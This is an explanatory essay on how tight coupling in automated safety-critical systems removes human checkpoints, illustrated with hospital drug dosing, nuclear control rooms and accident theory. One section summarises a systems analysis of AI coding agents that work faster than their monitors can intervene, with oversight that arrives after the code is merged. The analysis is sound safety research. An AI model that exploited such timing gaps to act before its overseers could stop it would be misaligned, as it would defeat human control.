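# Tight Coupling and the Loss of Human Checkpoints in Automated Safety-Critical Systems

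## What tight coupling is and what a checkpoint does

The steps of a process are tightly coupled when a change in one reaches the next with little time, slack or choice of route. Slack is spare time, capacity or material that lets a system absorb a disturbance. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term "tight coupling" central to the study of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999). Tight coupling matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment, because people there rely on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a point in a sequence where someone or something examines an action and can refuse it before it goes further. When automation decides, acts and records almost at once, there may be no checkpoint left, or only a nominal one.

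### A drug dose, step by step

In a hospital, a physician prescribes a drug, and a pharmacist verifies the order and sends the drug to the ward. A nurse checks the drug against the order and the patient, then gives the dose, often by setting an infusion pump. The nurse records the dose, and later a physician on rounds or a quality committee reviews the chart.

These people can catch different problems. A pharmacist who knows the usual doses can question an order that is a thousand times too large. A nurse can read the label and notice that the antibiotic is wrong, or take the patient's blood pressure and find it too low for the drug. The record and the review come too late to stop this dose, but they can stop the next one.

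*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) measured how often such catches happened. The study traced 334 errors behind 264 events in which a drug mistake injured or could have injured a patient, over six months in 1993 on 11 units of two Boston hospitals.

| Step at which the error arose | An example from the study | Errors | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 1 gram of the sedative lorazepam instead of 1 milligram | 130 | 63 (48%) |
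| Transcribing and verifying | A drug due every 8 hours charted as every 6 | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Dispensing | One antibiotic sent in place of another | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Giving | An overdose of heparin from a wrongly set pump | 126 | 2 (2%) |

Nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. Errors at the bedside almost always got through, most likely because nobody checks the drug after the nurse. The companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports that 48% of ordering errors were intercepted, compared with 0% of administration errors. It draws on the same patients, so it is not independent confirmation. Errors are also common when staff give drugs. A later overview, *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, estimates that they occur in 19.1% of opportunities for error at this stage, and that about 7% of prescriptions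 contain an error.

If a physician ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the Boston researchers counted three errors, one each at ordering, dispensing and administration, so some of the 126 bedside errors are failures to catch an earlier one. Even with separate steps, people intercepted only 91 of the 334 errors, or 27%.

Suppose a hospital runs the same sequence as one automated transaction. Within about a second, software reads the patient's record, selects a dose, checks it against stored limits, instructs the pump and logs the entry. The pharmacist has no chance to question the order, and no nurse is at the bedside to act on a blood pressure reading that hasn't been entered yet or to hear the patient mention a rash from last time. Staff can still review the log, but only after the drug has entered the patient's bloodstream.

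The software could catch some of the errors that people used to catch, perhaps more reliably than they did. In the Boston study, physicians wrote 15 orders for drugs to which the patient had a charted allergy, and a simple lookup should find nearly all of these. A rule that can block the dose counts as a checkpoint. It will not find an error in the patient's record, because the dose and the rule's test both come from that record.

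Hospitals already use auto-verification, in which software releases a medication order that no pharmacist has looked at. *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026) reports that after Providence Portland Medical Center in Oregon moved to electronic records, most emergency department orders bypassed pharmacist review, and only a short list of high-risk drugs still required it. The Joint Commission, an American hospital accreditor, rules out blanket auto-verification for selected drugs in its guidance *Medication Dispensing*. It expects a pharmacist to review every order, with limited exceptions, such as when waiting for the review could harm the patient.

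Emergency departments had made that point for years. *Changes in requirement for ED medication order review* quotes Robert Wise of the Joint Commission, who said that after its 2006 surveys the departments told the Commission that review before the dose slows the work and that the delay creates safety problems of its own. The Commission then allowed the departments to have a pharmacist review the order after the dose, when the pharmacist could still examine the order but could no longer refuse it.

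### The general sequence and what a checkpoint needs

Processes outside hospitals, such as a bank transfer or the opening of a valve in a chemical plant, follow the same order of steps. A person or system proposes an action, a second party approves it, a command goes to the equipment, and the equipment executes it. The action is then recorded and, after that, reviewed. In the drug example, the prescription is the proposal, the pharmacist's verification is the approval, and the nurse, after a last check, issues the command by starting the pump.

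An approval step on a flow chart is a checkpoint only if, among other things, the reviewer has enough time to examine the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a preprint on AI models that build, defend and test software, expresses this as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for a review. When the window is shorter than the review time, a person cannot approve each action, even if the procedure requires it.

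The examiner also needs some information from outside the thing being examined. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* followed 60 errors with chemotherapy drugs. All 25 errors that began with the prescription or its transcription reached the patient, but nurses stopped some of those that began in the pharmacy. A likely reason is that nurses compare the bag with the order, which can reveal a mistake in filling the bag but not a mistake in the order itself. Nurses in Boston caught 55 ordering errors, presumably because many of them could judge a common drug from their own knowledge, which is harder with a chemotherapy regimen.

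Finally, the examiner needs the power to refuse. *LERA* (2026), a preprint on human judgment in automated systems, argues that most arrangements with a "human in the loop" lack this power, because the action can still go ahead without any human judgment, and staff under pressure may bypass an approval or record it afterwards. The preprint argues from general grounds and does not count real systems, but it implies an easy test, which is to check what happens if the examiner does nothing. It also matters who holds the power. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) lists as dangerous an arrangement in which those who control the approval can also bring about the action with no outside decision.

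### Perrow's six marks

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's (2001) encyclopedia article on his theory, lists six signs of tight coupling, each with its loose opposite. The household examples added below are only illustrations.

| Mark of tight coupling | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | Caramel burns while the cook answers the door | Soup can stand with the heat off |
| Fixed order of steps | Foundations have to come before walls | Errands work in any order |
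| Only one method | An island with a single ferry | A town with a road and a railway |
| Little slack | Four minutes to change trains | An hour to change trains |
| Buffers only where designed in | A flat tyre on an empty road: the spare wheel in the boot, or nothing | A leaking roof: any bucket will do |
| Substitutions only where designed in | A printer that takes only its maker's cartridges | A cook without butter can use oil |

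People usually mean the first four marks when they call a system tightly coupled, but the last two bear more directly on checkpoints. Perrow writes that in a loosely coupled system, buffers and substitutes are "fortuitously available", meaning that they exist without anyone having planned them. The nurse who happens to hear about a rash is one such safeguard. An automated transaction contains only the checks its designers thought of, so joining the steps together can remove safeguards that nobody had documented and whose loss nobody would record.

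Coupling also varies with circumstances, so it makes more sense to ask how tightly coupled a process is under given conditions than to label a whole institution. Perrow counts hospitals among the tightly coupled systems, yet a routine morning dose on a general ward is fairly loosely coupled. It can wait ten minutes, another pharmacist can stand in, and sometimes a tablet will do instead of a drip. None of that is possible when the same drug is given during a resuscitation. Perrow's book treats dependence on time as central to tight coupling. Once a tightly coupled process has started, it has to finish within a certain period.

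Tight coupling is different from interactive complexity, which is the potential for parts to affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Perrow illustrates the difference with a dam and a university. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple, or "linear" in his terms. When a component fails, engineers can understand what has happened but cannot stop the failure from bringing down other components. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, courses and people affect each other in unplanned ways, but little harm follows because another teacher can replace an absent one, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

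Tight coupling leaves the examiner at a checkpoint no time to refuse, and interactive complexity takes away the understanding needed to decide whether to refuse. More time does not always restore that understanding. Perrow thought that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents that no amount of effort can prevent, but other researchers dispute this.

Perrow also conceded that the world was more loosely coupled than many had feared. When computer clocks reached the year 2000, many systems failed, including cash machines and power plants, but the failures stayed separate. He credited earlier repairs and general alertness, and also concluded that a single plant or aircraft can be tightly coupled inside while its links to other systems remain loose. That evidence is a quarter of a century old, and it is of little use for judging organisations that have since come to share the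 same software and data services.

### Where the person stands

How far a person can still refuse depends on where the automation places that person in relation to the act. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, described a scale of ten levels. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the condensed version that later authors generally use. At levels 1 to 4 the computer offers no help, or a range of options, or a few, or one, and the person decides. The remaining levels give four positions:

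- The person approves before the act. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person agrees.
- The person holds a veto window, a limited period in which to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead (level 6).
- The person learns of the action afterwards, either always (level 7) or on request (level 8).
- The person may never learn of it. At level 9 the computer's own rules determine whether it reports anything, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person at all.

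The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If they are asleep, overloaded or looking at another screen, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 onwards, nobody can refuse that particular act, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out.

Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the scale. The original table described "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. A drug dose involves several such steps, so a pump may regulate its flow at level 10 while a physician approves the order at level 5. The condensed list also changed the wording of level 6, from the computer informing the human "in plenty of time to stop it" in the fuller version to the human having a restricted time to veto. A person who approves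 an action can also have less control than the assigned level indicates. If the computer has filtered the options and the person can't otherwise find out what they were, it is unclear which of them is choosing.

A prescription service in Utah is designed to move up this scale in stages. Doctronic, an AI system, has renewed prescriptions there since around the beginning of 2026 under a programme that waives certain state rules. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the system reviews the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and, if the answers fit, sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy. It sends uncertain cases to a physician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes three stages. Company physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is sent, which is level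 5. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, which is level 7. The system then works alone and refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it, which is close to level 9.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors still reviewed every order, that the company expected to move to full automation soon, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked in March for a halt. According to company data relayed by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. This could equally mean that the system is cautious and often hands cases over or that many patients don't finish the process. Renewals still go to a pharmacy, where someone outside the company can question them, though probably without seeing the answers they are based on.

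### Automation can tighten or loosen coupling

Automation does not always tighten coupling. Perrow notes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before technology made separation rules and narrow routes feasible. The added distance between aircraft allowed time to correct mistakes. In a hospital, software that gathers the laboratory results and allergy history before the pharmacist opens an order leaves the pharmacist more time for judgment. Giving the same software authority to release the order removes the pharmacist from the sequence.

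How dangerous a system is therefore depends on whether people can undo its actions as well as on how fast it acts. A fast action that someone can undo may do less harm than a slow one that nobody can. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility above every other criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because being able to undo an error limits the harm it does. An injected drug, for example, is hard to reverse however slowly it is given.

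Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, find both effects in the nuclear field. Automation that processes warning data and passes on orders quickly could give national leaders more time to decide in a crisis. But unintended escalation could become more likely if conventional forces have to fight at machine speed or operators defer to a system's output instead of using their own judgment. They expect the outcome to depend on where in the chain a state places the automation, how the automation is designed, and the training and habits of its operators.

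## Whether accidents in tightly coupled systems can be prevented

Perrow's view that some accidents cannot be prevented grew out of his analysis of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where over half of a reactor's core melted in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal* he traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together the failures produced correct yet misleading readings. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made the accident worse. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could mislead a crew this way.

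About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived realized something the crew had missed. Perrow writes that without this insight, the whole core could have melted and breached the containment. The crew had had far more time than an automated transaction would allow, but they lacked a correct picture of the reactor and hadn't found the fault. The newcomer may have helped simply by not sharing their assumptions.

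### Perrow's argument

Perrow's argument from this and other cases runs as follows:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings.
2. Designers therefore add safeguards such as alarms, buffers and duplicate parts.
3. In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures occasionally combine in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.
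4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.
5. Nobody can list all such combinations beforehand, and extra safeguards add parts that can interact in their turn, so greater effort cannot rule these accidents out.
6. Where such an accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas, society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it with simpler interactions and looser coupling.

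Perrow calls these events system accidents. He considers them "normal" because they arise from the system's structure, although they may be very rare. He distinguishes them from component-failure accidents, which are far more common and are preventable. He counts the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl reactor disasters, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal, India, as preventable because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes. His claim that accidents are inevitable therefore applies to far fewer disasters than people often assume.

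The theory is also hard to refute, because if accidents are inevitable but rare, it is consistent with both a plant that runs for forty years without one and a plant that melts down. Perrow adds that even a serious failure needs bad luck to become a catastrophe. The US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases in 20 years that could have become disasters like Bhopal, but the other necessary conditions, such as an unfavourable wind and a crowded neighbourhood, were missing. A good safety record can therefore include many serious failures that did not become catastrophes only because of chance.

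In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call it a common misconception that unforeseeable interactions explain disasters such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal. In their view, people knew about the hazards beforehand, and organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Perrow would agree about Chernobyl and Bhopal, so the disagreement is over Three Mile Island. Three of the four failures in that accident had occurred before, which favours Kroll and colleagues, but people could have known about each failure without foreseeing their combined effect.

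Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should control systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Tight coupling requires central control, because the process moves fast along a fixed path and only people at the top of the organisation can see all of it. But only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures, so interactive complexity requires local control. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to have both. He found that risky systems usually favoured central control, and he saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make them less efficient. Automation also tends to favour central control, because designers choose the response in advance and the system carries it out quickly and uniformly. An operator who notices something odd then has less room to act on it.

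### The high-reliability reply

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte arranged fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers, and the group also studied air traffic control, electricity networks and nuclear power stations. They and later colleagues, notably the organisational theorist Karl Weick, called these high-reliability organisations.

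In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) regarded flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity they had studied. They wrote that the work is too complex for anyone on or off the ship to know the content and sequence of every task. They found the crew's daily work surprisingly flexible, having expected a ship run by the book, with a constant stream of formal orders.

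The carriers seemed to have solved Perrow's dilemma by combining both kinds of control. The Navy keeps a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Weick argued that common training and socialisation let people decide on the spot and still respond in the same way. The crews also duplicate important checks. At least three people, overseen by the officer in charge of flight operations, control the setting of the arresting gear that stops landing aircraft.

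Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. Many people hold this power to refuse. The checkpoint works because the decision is simple and a refusal does little harm, since the pilot can usually try again or land elsewhere.

Flight Safety Australia cites US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, a fall of 99%. These are counts rather than accident rates, so they also depend on how many aircraft the Navy had and how much they flew. Carriers also acquired angled decks, steam catapults and mirror landing systems over the decades, so the totals do not show how much of the fall is due to better equipment and how much to better organisation.

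Dulac and colleagues also criticise Roberts's definition of high reliability. She proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A hazardous operation that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it could have a disaster every day and still qualify. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and they note that the rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

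### Were the safe systems tightly coupled?

The more damaging objection from Dulac and colleagues is that the Berkeley group had studied systems with a good deal of slack. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and limited what passes between them mainly to the handover of an aircraft from one controller to the next. They reserved different parts of the airspace for different kinds of flight. They also kept aircraft well apart, which Perrow too had credited with loosening the system.

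The same applies to carriers in peacetime, when the researchers observed them. A captain can delay flights, divert aircraft or cancel an exercise in bad weather without serious consequences, but war removes much of that slack. Dulac and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, a warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner, as a sign that combat changes performance, but they found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war.

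Their case that these systems are not interactively complex is weaker. It relies on a statement by La Porte and Paula Consolini that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about their work. Rochlin and colleagues had written that nobody can know every task on a carrier. These statements can both be true, because a crew may understand every catapult and cable while no single person can follow how all the tasks affect each other. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, also notes that the original studies covered subunits such as flight operations rather than whole organisations, and these need not represent the whole ship.

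If the aircraft carriers and air traffic control were loosely coupled, their safety record fits Perrow's theory. The record then doesn't show whether the habits of a good flight deck crew would prevent accidents in a process that nobody can delay or divert.

Dulac and colleagues also criticize Perrow's pessimism, objecting that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning duplicate parts or checks. They accept that redundancy can add complexity and encourage risk-taking, a point that the political scientist Scott Sagan developed further. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or shape plugs so that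 they fit only the right socket. They can also limit the harm an accident does without foreseeing every cause, for example by equipping a ship with lifeboats.

This is not entirely fair to Perrow, who did recommend redesign for looser coupling. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what such redesign sacrifices. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow stressed the losses, describing Canadian reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American ones but far less efficient. Neither side gives a general estimate of these losses, which probably vary a great deal between industries.

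### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a matter of control rather than of preventing individual parts from failing. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), describes any activity as a loop in which a controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a process model, a working picture of the state of the process and the ways it can change. When that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even if every component works as specified.

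Dulac and colleagues use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as proof of landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required, so a second copy of either would not have helped. The design needed to enforce the constraint that the engines stay on until the spacecraft reached the surface.

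The same loops connect people and institutions. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested water, and the private companies that took over testing had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the ministries concerned. Officials still had the power to intervene, but the checkpoint stopped working because they no longer received the information that would have prompted them to act.

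Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such weaknesses before an accident. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops and ask how each control action could be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) sets out the four possibilities that STPA considers. The examples here apply them to a pharmacist's power to hold a drug order.

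| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The pharmacist does not hold an order for a thousandfold overdose |
| Wrong for the situation | The pharmacist holds a drug that a patient in cardiac arrest needs at once |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The pharmacist places the hold after the nurse has given the dose |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pharmacist lifts the hold before a blood test comes back, or keeps it after the physician has corrected the order |

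If the hospital automates the whole sequence, the analysts will find that nobody in the loop can place a hold, so a control action is absent for every overdose the software misses. If the hospital keeps the pharmacist but moves the review to after the dose, the loop still has a controller with an action to take and feedback to base it on, but the action always comes too late. The review would still appear on a list of safeguards, but the analysts would identify it as a hazard.

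The analysts then look for causes. A controller may have good information and still decide badly, or may act on information that is late or false. A correct command may fail to reach the process, or the process may not respond to it. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, more training for a pharmacist does not help if the pump never receives the pharmacist's hold.

Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, make the timing more exact. They divide the time before an action into three kinds of window. In a must-start window *M*, the action has to begin before the window closes or the hazard will follow. In a must-not-start window *N*, beginning the action causes the hazard immediately. In a can-start window *C*, the controller can safely act or wait. If *T* is all the time before the must-start window closes, then

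*C* = *T* ∖ (*M* ∪ *N*),

which is simply the time left after removing the other two windows.

Their example is a car joining a motorway. The driver has to merge before the lane runs out but must not merge while the traffic leaves no gap. If no gap appears before the end of the lane, *M* lies entirely inside *N* and no safe decision exists. A driver who finds a gap only at the last moment is also too late, because merging takes time. A decision to merge can also be right when the driver makes it but become unsafe when the traffic closes up. Similarly, an approval at a checkpoint can be right when someone gives it but stale by the time the action occurs, because the state of the system has changed.

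Sun and Fleming note that STPA's results depend on how analysts model a design, and that it gives them limited help in finding the causes of hazardous actions. It also does not estimate how likely an accident is. Analysts can use it to find missing or late checkpoints and to remove whole classes of accident, but not to prove that no dangerous interaction remains. Perrow's claim about unforeseen combinations therefore still holds, but it is less of a reason to despair of preventing accidents.

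### A systems analysis of AI coding agents

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write and run code. They also used two related methods, one that checks whether a published plan of control is complete and another that examines how ordinary variations in work can add up to a hazard. The researchers based the company on public documents, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed that it already had automated monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could do. They defined loss of control as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

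One of the eight hazards they identified is an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. OpenAI says a human reviews a flagged case around 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Anthropic describes tasks that last for hours or a whole day, and the number of actions between two human checkpoints grows with the length of the task. The review delay and the long tasks may not occur together at any one company.

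Monitoring that begins after a session has ended can also finish after the decision it should inform. The reviewer may receive the monitor's risk score only after the company has merged the code into its main codebase. Without the score, the reviewer has had to rely on the developer's endorsement, fixed company rules, and the code together with the agent's own explanation of it. Even if the monitor scored the session correctly and the safety team responded properly, the command to stop the agent comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues attribute this to slow internal procedures, delayed signals, and automated pipelines that have already passed the output on.

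One proposed constraint is that oversight should be fast enough to intervene in any action that matters for safety. When it isn't, the company should slow the agent down or hold its output in a buffer until the reviewers catch up. This puts slack back into the process, much as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft apart.

The public documents also name an executive who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to restrict or pause it. The researchers stress that the company may have given someone this authority without saying so publicly.

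These failures are possible, but the study does not show that they occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data from inside a company, so they did not estimate probabilities or rank the hazards. Other analysts could reasonably draw the loops differently. The team used a language model to generate about 250 accident scenarios, which people then checked, and a separate instance of the model to group them. They therefore describe the result as a list of candidates. The point about late monitoring is still fairly secure because it follows from the order of events that the companies describe.

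### Testing the theory

Perrow placed whole industries on a chart by coupling and complexity. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compares the chart with accident records and finds a poor match. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years and commercial aviation had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining is in a safer part of the chart but has historically been very dangerous.

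The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Perrow's prediction was about system accidents, and he expected mines to have many ordinary, preventable accidents. Leveson and colleagues also cite the high accident rates of oil refineries and chemical plants against him, counting both as manufacturing, which he considered relatively safe. But Perrow listed chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems, so those rates would support him. A fair test would need to distinguish system accidents from other accidents without first considering how tightly coupled the system is.

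A study of whether accidents in tightly coupled systems can be prevented would need to include systems that have not had accidents. Perrow himself complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident and never examine the plants where the same conditions did no harm.

Studies of many plants within one industry avoid some of these problems, since the hazards are similar. Frederick Wolf took this approach in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), where he noted that the theory had been tested very few times since Perrow's book appeared in 1984. His follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), covered 70 US petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf used resource availability as an organisational factor associated with coupling, since a plant with few spare resources has little slack. He found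 a statistically significant relationship between resource availability and reliability (p = .01).

The result supports part of the theory. A p-value of .01 means that if there were no relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance in about one sample in a hundred, but it does not measure the size of the effect. Resources also affect more than coupling, since a refinery with ample staff and money may maintain its equipment better and train its operators longer, as the high-reliability researchers would recommend. The finding therefore suggests that slack is associated with reliability, but it does not show whether accidents become inevitable without slack.

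An advantage of Wolf's approach is that researchers can assess a plant's resources without knowing its accident history. Perrow, by contrast, conceded in a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues that he might have inferred the degree of coupling on his chart from a rough idea of how often accidents happened. For example, he might have reasoned that air traffic control had few accidents, so it "must" be loosely coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" within his own scheme and called for tests on other systems with stricter definitions.

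Leveson and colleagues think that researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by rating individual system designs instead of whole industries. Two nuclear reactors, for example, may differ greatly in coupling. Engineers also distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling through time, shared data or control, and a system can be tightly coupled in one way and loosely in another.

An analyst can measure the coupling of a single process before anything goes wrong by timing how long a step can wait, counting the alternative routes, and checking what stocks and staff are in reserve. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies see similar figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the volume of AI-written changes relative to the reviewers' capacity. These measurements do not provide a single scale for comparing a refinery with a hospital, and supporting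 the claim that whole industries are destined for accidents would require something like that scale.

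## How much time people need to intervene and how much they have

Anyone who can time the steps of a process can also work out whether a person at a checkpoint has any chance of stopping it. Available time is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. Required time is the time a person needs to intervene successfully, and it has five parts:

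*T*(required) = detection + diagnosis + decision + action + process response

The person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose what to do, and do it. The process then needs time to respond, because a valve takes a while to close and a hot vessel keeps heating after the operator has cut the power. A human checkpoint counts as a safeguard only if

*T*(required) ≤ *T*(available).

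### A worked example

Suppose the cooling fails on a chemical reactor and an alarm sounds. The operator needs 15 seconds to notice the alarm, 40 to find the cause, 15 to decide on a shutdown and 10 to carry it out. The reaction takes another 20 seconds to die down, so the required time is 100 seconds.

| Available time | Margin | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 200 seconds | Check a second instrument, ask a colleague, and still shut down in time |
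| 2 minutes | 20 seconds | Shut down in time if every step goes as planned |
| 30 seconds | −70 seconds | Nothing that prevents the harm |

In the last case, the plant needs an automatic shutdown or a slower process. Better training would not be enough, because even an operator who knew the cause and the remedy at once would need 45 seconds to notice the alarm, act and wait for the reaction to stop.

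Giving people two minutes to intervene is less safe than it looks, because the time they need varies between people and occasions. Suppose the median is 100 seconds and about two thirds of attempts take between 67 and 149 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow attempts, about 32% of attempts will take longer than two minutes, but only about 0.3% will take longer than five. A designer who compares only the typical required time with the available time would approve both limits.

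The condition is also harder to meet when one person watches many actions. The operator in the example can manage a single case, which keeps them busy for 80 of the 100 seconds. But if a new case arrives every minute, the backlog grows without limit.

When monitoring is slow, detection can take up most of the time people need to intervene. Carlucci and colleagues compare a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed of an AI agent's actions. With that delay, monitoring cannot prevent harm that becomes irreversible within half an hour.

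### How SPAR-H converts time into a chance of error

Nuclear safety analysts estimate how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a task and use the result to calculate the plant's overall risk. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It starts from a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then multiplies the nominal probability by factors for eight conditions, including stress, complexity, training and available time.

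*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces SPAR-H's levels of available time to an older handbook method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). THERP gives the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a certain time.

| Time level in SPAR-H | Corresponding time in THERP | Multiplier | Chance of a diagnosis error |
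|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 minute | none | 1 |
| Barely adequate | 20 minutes | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nominal | 30 minutes | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra | 1 hour | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expansive | 1 day | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

These values are for a plant at full power with every other condition normal. Cutting the available time from thirty minutes to twenty makes an error ten times as likely. SPAR-H omits the value of 0.5 that THERP, the older handbook, gives for ten minutes, so an analyst who considers ten minutes "barely adequate" will use 0.1, a fifth of THERP's value.

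Other conditions can make a shortage of time worse. High stress doubles the estimate and high complexity multiplies it by five, so together with barely adequate time they give a combined factor *F* of 100. Simple multiplication would raise 0.01 to 1, making failure certain. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the manual therefore uses a correction that keeps the result below 1:

*P* = 0.01*F* / (0.01(*F* − 1) + 1)

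With *F* = 100, this gives about 0.5. The correction keeps the arithmetic valid, but it doesn't show that the conditions combine in this way. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply and may not be independent.

Analysts also cannot apply THERP's table directly to the reactor example. The table covers the diagnosis of an abnormal event in a nuclear control room, and its failure rate for a crew with five minutes is at least one half. The operator in the example faces only one alarm with a familiar cause. To judge whether the available time is enough, analysts first need to estimate how long that particular problem takes.

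### How well the estimates hold up

The best test of such methods took place in a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared the performance of 14 licensed crews with predictions by 13 teams of analysts. Each crew handled an easier and a harder version of two emergencies. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

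In one emergency, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the easier version, but only seven did in the harder version, in which some radiation readings had failed.

The analysts' estimates varied widely from method to method, even though every team had the same detailed descriptions. Some estimates were too low for the hardest tasks, and many ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator can't safely treat any method's estimates as an upper limit.

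Two teams used SPAR-H, and only one was too optimistic about the hardest tasks. That team usually classified the work as action rather than diagnosis because the crews were following written procedures, so it started from a base error probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. This tenfold difference is as large as the one between nominal and barely adequate time. The NRC study found that crews keep interpreting and deciding while they follow a procedure, and recommended always including diagnosis.

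The study could test high error probabilities much better than low ones. If none of 14 crews fails a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence limit. The results therefore cannot confirm an error probability as low as 1%.

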